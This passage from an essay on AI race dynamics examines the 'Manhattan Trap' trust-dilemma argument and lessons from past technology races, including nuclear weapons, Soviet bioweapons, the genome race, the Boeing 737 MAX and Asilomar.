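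The threat works only if a government can tell what its rival is doing. A large data centre is easy to find, but it is hard to tell what it is being used for. Even METR's researchers, who had privileged access to Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much its research had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Rendall and colleagues add that cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over something that looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

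### The "Manhattan Trap"

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. A system able to defeat another country's armed forces might also be too powerful for its developers to control, and whoever did control it could overpower their own country's institutions.

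Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident the other would too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each gains by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a country values winning with a controllable AI at 1, a world in which neither races at 0.8, a rival's success at 0.2, and loss of control at 0. A country racing alone has a 30% chance of losing control. If both race, that chance is 50% and each is equally likely to win. A country then expects 0.7 from racing alone, so it does better to hold back if its rival does. If its rival races, it expects 0.3 from racing too and 0.14 from holding back, so it does better to race.

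| Country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Race | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Each country does best by copying the other, which makes this a trust dilemma. If the lone racer's risk were only 10%, racing alone would be worth 0.90, and keeping a promise to hold back would no longer be in either country's interest. Sabotage could change that. If it stopped a lone racer half the time and left it with 0.6, racing alone would be worth 0.75, which is less than the 0.80 each country gets when both hold back. The disagreement over racing therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments think superintelligence would be in their own hands, and on whether they could catch a country that broke its promise.

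The argument is weaker when applied to a government with more modest aims. A country that wants economic growth and somewhat better weapons need not believe that a decisive advantage is possible, so it may see little danger in moving quickly. But without that belief, it also has much less reason to accept extreme risks to stay ahead, because falling behind for a few years would not be a catastrophe.

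Any agreement might also work only for a limited time. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms could eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which is much harder for governments to monitor than a few large data centres. They suggest that countries share safety research even without a wider agreement, since no government benefits if a rival loses control of its AI.

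### Whether states are racing toward self-improving AI

There is strong public evidence that governments want to lead in AI, but only weak evidence that they are racing toward self-improving AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The US export controls are more concrete and are clearly meant to hold China back. But they restrict computing power for almost any use, and recent changes removed a planned control on model weights. A government trying to keep a self-improving system to itself would have reason to retain that control.

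China's conduct looks even less like a sprint. Rendall and colleagues find little sign, at least in public, that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that it isn't sprinting, since a government that expected the race to end in two or three years would probably have let its companies buy every chip they could get. Beijing may instead be preparing for a long competition in which dependence on American chips is a weakness. A secret programme could still exist without any of these public signs.

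Companies refer to the race more readily. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of them may sincerely believe it, but the story is also commercially useful and can support different policies. Aschenbrenner used rivalry with China to argue for a larger American lead, while Huang used it to argue for selling China more chips.

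## What past technology races show

Governments misjudged their rivals in earlier technology races too. The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. It then predicted that the Soviet Union would get the bomb almost four years later than it did, and in the late 1950s it greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. The long history of nuclear weapons also shows which governments paid to enter such a race and which stayed out.

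### What the first atomic bombs cost

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) converts this to about $30 billion in 2012 prices. OpenAI has committed to spend more than that on computing in 2026 alone, even after adjusting for inflation since 2012.

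| Part of the project | What it did | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enriched uranium by gas diffusion | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriched uranium with magnets | $478 million | 25% |
| Hanford | Made plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos | Designed the bombs | $74 million | 4% |

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants that produced the bomb's explosive material, and very little went to the design laboratory at Los Alamos. Wellerstein concludes that industrial production was a bigger obstacle than science. German physicists understood much of the theory, but Germany never came close to producing the material on an industrial scale.

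Some of the Manhattan Project's cost came from not knowing which methods would work. K-25 and Y-12 enriched uranium in different ways, and the project built both because nobody could be sure of either. K-25 proved cheaper to run, and the government shut down most of Y-12 soon after the war. A country that started later and knew which method to choose could have avoided about a quarter of the cost.

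### How quickly the Soviet Union followed

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Five days before the Soviet test, a CIA report had repeated the agency's forecast that mid-1953 was the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the error largely to overconfidence about uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment. Analysts assumed that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviet programme back, but the programme was using deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

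The analysts had a strong clue. A chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. That was at least 70 times the American rate of production, and enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that this conflicted with their estimate of the ore reserves, but they trusted the estimate.

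The Soviet Union also had help that American analysts had not properly allowed for, from spies in the Manhattan Project, captured German scientists and American publications. Steury adds that the Soviets had the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb could work.

The gap was shorter for the hydrogen bomb, though its length depends on which Soviet test is counted. The first Soviet thermonuclear test came nine months after the first American one, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But that device had a more limited design, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb comparable to the American one until November 1955, three years after the United States. Estimates of how far open-weight AI models lag behind the frontier similarly depend on what counts as catching up.

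The hurry to catch up harmed people who had no say in it. From 1949, the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, exposing tens of thousands of villagers. Secrecy and the government's indifference to the villagers also contributed to the harm.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine today. Most countries never tried to get them. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek) finds that 31 countries at least explored the idea, 17 launched a weapons programme and ten acquired usable weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up.

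Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, finds that early nuclear weapons programmes succeeded more often and faster than later ones. All seven dedicated programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years. If cost and technical difficulty had been the main obstacles, the later programmes should have done better, because much of the science had become public.

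Hymans argues that poor management held back some nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium, in his view because Saddam Hussein's regime interfered with its scientists and divided them. China was much poorer, but it tested a bomb nine years after starting because the general in charge let the experts make technical decisions. By the 1970s, however, many of the countries best able to build a bomb had decided against it, so the remaining programmes may have been unusually weak from the start.

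Carl Robichaud puts more weight on choice in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. American and Soviet allies could rely on a superpower's protection if they gave up the bomb. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and later export controls made a secret programme slower and riskier, and a government that tried one could face sanctions or an air strike. Robichaud thinks a growing norm against having the bomb may have mattered even more. Civilian nuclear power gives a country some of the skills needed to build a bomb, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that it can also discourage a weapons programme by making one easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

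### Racing against a rival that had stopped

Fear of Germany was a reasonable motive for the Manhattan Project in 1942, when some of its scientists expected German atomic bombs within a year. But that same year, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave the work low priority. British intelligence had largely concluded this by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rule out a German bomb until every sign of one had another explanation.

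The Manhattan Project continued after better evidence showed that Germany had no bomb. An American intelligence mission found this evidence in documents in Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader calling it "irrefutable". The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month because the threat of a German bomb had been his reason for working there.

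*Rotblat Account* explains why others stayed on the bomb project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Groves had told him in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. By then, the race with Germany was only one of several reasons to continue.

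The "missile gap" of the late 1950s began with two Soviet successes in 1957, the test of an intercontinental missile and the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. The following year, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign. By September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. Historians now usually put the true number at four.

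Analysts knew that the Soviet missile worked but not how many had been deployed, and many assumed that the Soviet Union would therefore build a lot of them. Air Force intelligence still reasoned this way in 1961. In a dissent recorded in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, it argued that about 50 launchers were likely, partly because more than 18 months had passed since the missile became ready for use. The Air Force had an interest in a high estimate because it would have operated many of the American missiles built in response. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and their estimates were more accurate. Satellite photographs, spies and intercepted messages settled most of the question of deployment in late 1961, according to CIA (1975).

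The mistaken estimates were only one of the reasons the United States had to build missiles faster. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it, though the agency was defending its own work. In October 1961 Kennedy had a senior defence official publicly describe American superiority. Reeves suggests in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy wanted to correct the impression of weakness his campaign had given. The build-up continued, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

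The Soviet Union did expand its missile force eventually. A later estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The American build-up may have encouraged this, but the Soviets had other reasons to want more missiles, including their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, everyone can be better off not knowing who is ahead. In these two cases, however, ignorance kept the competition going. Teams in the model know that they lack this information, whereas American officials relied on their fears or on a number that suited them.

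### A weapons programme that grew after the ban

Biological weapons are much cheaper to develop than nuclear ones, and an ordinary vaccine factory can hide much of the work. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up soon after the signing, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

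The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the United States was cheating too. He changed his mind only when he visited the abandoned American facilities in December 1991. The Soviet scientists had been racing a rival that had stopped more than 20 years before his visit. It is less clear whether their leaders shared the mistake, since a government might also cheat because it expects to be the only one with the weapon.

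In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved this in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by mapping the victims, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Alibek attributes the leak to a missing air filter, a mistake any factory could make. But a secret programme has no outside inspectors to catch such a mistake and cannot warn the neighbours afterwards.

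### The race to sequence the human genome

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, to do it in three years for about a tenth of the cost. His team broke the whole genome into small pieces, read them on new automated machines and used computers to put them back in order. The public project had considered this approach too risky for such a large genome.

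The public project responded by bringing forward its deadline and settling for a rough draft first. Both teams announced drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished a much better version in 2003, two years ahead of its original plan. Here competition seems to have sped up useful work with little loss of safety. The draft had gaps and errors, but these could be corrected later, and nobody would be hurt in the meantime.

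Celera's lower price also depended on combining its own data with data that the public laboratories released within a day. The two sides later disagreed about how much this had helped. A follower that copies a leader's published work will always look cheap if the leader's costs are left out, as they are in some accounts of inexpensive AI models.

A larger change in cost came after the race. *DNA Sequencing Costs*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, gives these approximate figures for sequencing one human genome.

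| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| October 2007 | $7 million |
| October 2011 | $8,000 |
| May 2022 | $500 |

Sequencing costs collapsed after 2007 because of new kinds of machine, rather than the original competitors' methods. Thousands of laboratories could then sequence a human genome, which only two large teams had managed in 2000. However, one company, Illumina, came to dominate machine sales. Builders of self-modifying scaffolds similarly do cheap work of their own but rely on a few suppliers of base models.

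Keeping results private also slowed later research. For up to two years, Celera charged for access to genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), found 20% to 30% less subsequent research and product development on these genes than on genes that had been public from the start.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Developing a new airliner costs billions of dollars, and for decades only two companies, Boeing and Airbus, have sold large ones in volume worldwide. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had been considering a completely new design, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on its 737 instead.

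The larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor in use failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure. The company tried hard to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production. It also wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training became necessary. Boeing left the flight-control software MCAS out of the pilots' manuals,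 although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

The committee also blamed poor technical assumptions, a culture of concealment, and a regulator that let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking. Indonesian investigators found that maintenance errors had preceded the first crash. Airbus faced the same competitive pressure but had no comparable disaster with the A320neo. Competition helps explain why Boeing rushed, but can't by itself explain why the work was done so badly.

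The incentives that should have protected passengers came too late. The crashes grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and eventually cost Boeing far more than a better sensor system would have. But airlines could not see the flaw when they ordered the aircraft, and passengers rarely know which model they will fly on. Even after the first crash, the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The regulator had estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

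### Studies of whole industries

The 737 MAX is famous because it crashed, so it is weak evidence of how often competition makes products less safe. Statistical studies avoid this problem by including companies that had no disaster, but their results are mixed.

The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, letting them compete on price and routes while keeping safety rules. Accident rates kept falling, according to Nancy Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1992). In *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (1993), Mark Kennet found that airlines went longer between engine overhauls after deregulation, but he found no rise in engine failures. Better technology was making flying safer over the same period, so a small harmful effect of deregulation could be hard to detect.

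Profit may affect safety more than the number of competitors does. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Those with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, especially if they were small. An earlier study, Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986), had found no significant relationship. If Rose is right, competition is most dangerous when it leaves companies short of money, and a small AI developer approaching its next funding round might skip safety precautions that a rich one would take.

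Economists have a similar theory about banks. A bank that expects high future profits has a lot to lose if it fails, so it is careful. Michael Keeley found in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that large American banks with more market power held more capital against losses. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin tested cause and effect more directly in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017). American states had opened their borders to outside banks at different times, so otherwise similar banks faced different amounts of new competition, and those that faced more became riskier.

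Other studies of banks suggest the opposite. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2006), John Boyd, Gianni De Nicoló and Abu Al Jalal found that banks were more likely to fail in concentrated markets, in the United States and in 134 less industrialised countries. One possible reason is that a bank with little competition charges more for loans, so its borrowers have to take bigger risks to repay them. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found in 1998 that loan losses fell sharply after American states let banks open branches more freely, apparently because better banks took business from worse ones.

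Both findings can be true. Suppose a careful bank loses 1% of its loans and a careless one loses 3%, and each has half the market, for an average of 2%. If competition raises both rates by a fifth but gives the careful bank 80% of the market, the average falls to about 1.7%, even though each bank has become riskier. A lower average is less reassuring for a technology in which one bad accident could affect everyone, because the careless developer still exists.

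The effect of competition also depends on what customers can see. In the 1990s, British hospitals competed for contracts partly on price. Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times, which are easy to observe, but more deaths after heart attacks. From 2006, English hospitals competed at fixed prices, and patients had more information and choice. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that this form of competition saved lives.

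Customers sometimes want the unsafe product. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, because a driver whose car failed could go elsewhere next time. External auditors of AI companies, which the White House accord recommends, could face the same temptation to be lenient if the companies choose and pay them.

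### Restraint at Asilomar

Biologists once slowed down together before any accident happened. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments that moved genes between species. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new toxins or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

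Several things made this easier than it would be in AI today. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most American ones relied on NIH money, which they could lose by breaking the rules. The pause lasted only months. There was also little commercial pressure, since Genentech, the first company to build a major business on the technique, wasn't founded until 1976.

Competition soon put pressure on the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with a Harvard group to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one. No harm resulted, but the breach shows how quickly the chance of a large gain can strain an agreement that had held when there was little to gain. AI companies tried to agree on a common pace only after they already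 stood to gain a lot.

### How far the comparison holds

Software is far easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium design, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build the reactors and factories. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model within days on a few racks of chips. The nuclear record therefore understates how useful theft would be in AI. However, a thief would still lack the compute and organisation to train the next model, much as Soviet scientists with a design still lacked plutonium.

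A stolen or copied model also loses its value faster than a stolen bomb design. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still deter an enemy, so a country can stop once it has a few. An AI developer that stops soon falls behind, so it has to pay for each new generation of models. High costs may therefore keep followers out of the AI frontier for longer than they kept countries from getting nuclear weapons, even while older models spread widely.

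Robichaud suggests that computing could serve as a point of control in AI, as enriched uranium and plutonium do for nuclear weapons. Large data centres are visible and chips can be counted. But the uranium estimates of the 1940s show the risk of counting only known supplies, particularly when a rival can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Counting chips also doesn't measure how good a rival's algorithms are, and nobody can find a self-modifying scaffold on an ordinary computer that way.

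Governments could also give up the bomb without giving up much else, because it has almost no civilian use. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI is useful for nearly everything and harder to keep from others. A treaty that limited who may have capable AI would deny its members medicine, software and economic growth. A narrower agreement, such as one restricting AI systems from training their successors without supervision, would be closer to the nuclear case. But the nuclear rules took about 30 years to become strong, and they tightened mainly after shocks such as India's 1974 test.

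The famous races are also a biased sample. Suppose 10 races in 100 end in disaster, and historians write about all of those but only 10 of the other 90. Half of the races they write about would then end in disaster, five times the true rate. Well-known cases therefore cannot show how likely an AI race is to go wrong.

Such cases can still show what is possible. Boeing and Airbus had almost no other competitors because the cost of entry kept others out, yet Boeing rushed an unsafe aircraft into service. The Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological programme both continued at full speed after their rivals had given up. American officials believed that Germany was well ahead until 1944, when, as the historian Vince Houghton recounts, their own intelligence service corrected the mistake. Within a few years, they had underestimated the Soviet Union. An AI company or government that can only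 guess at a competitor's progress could make either mistake.
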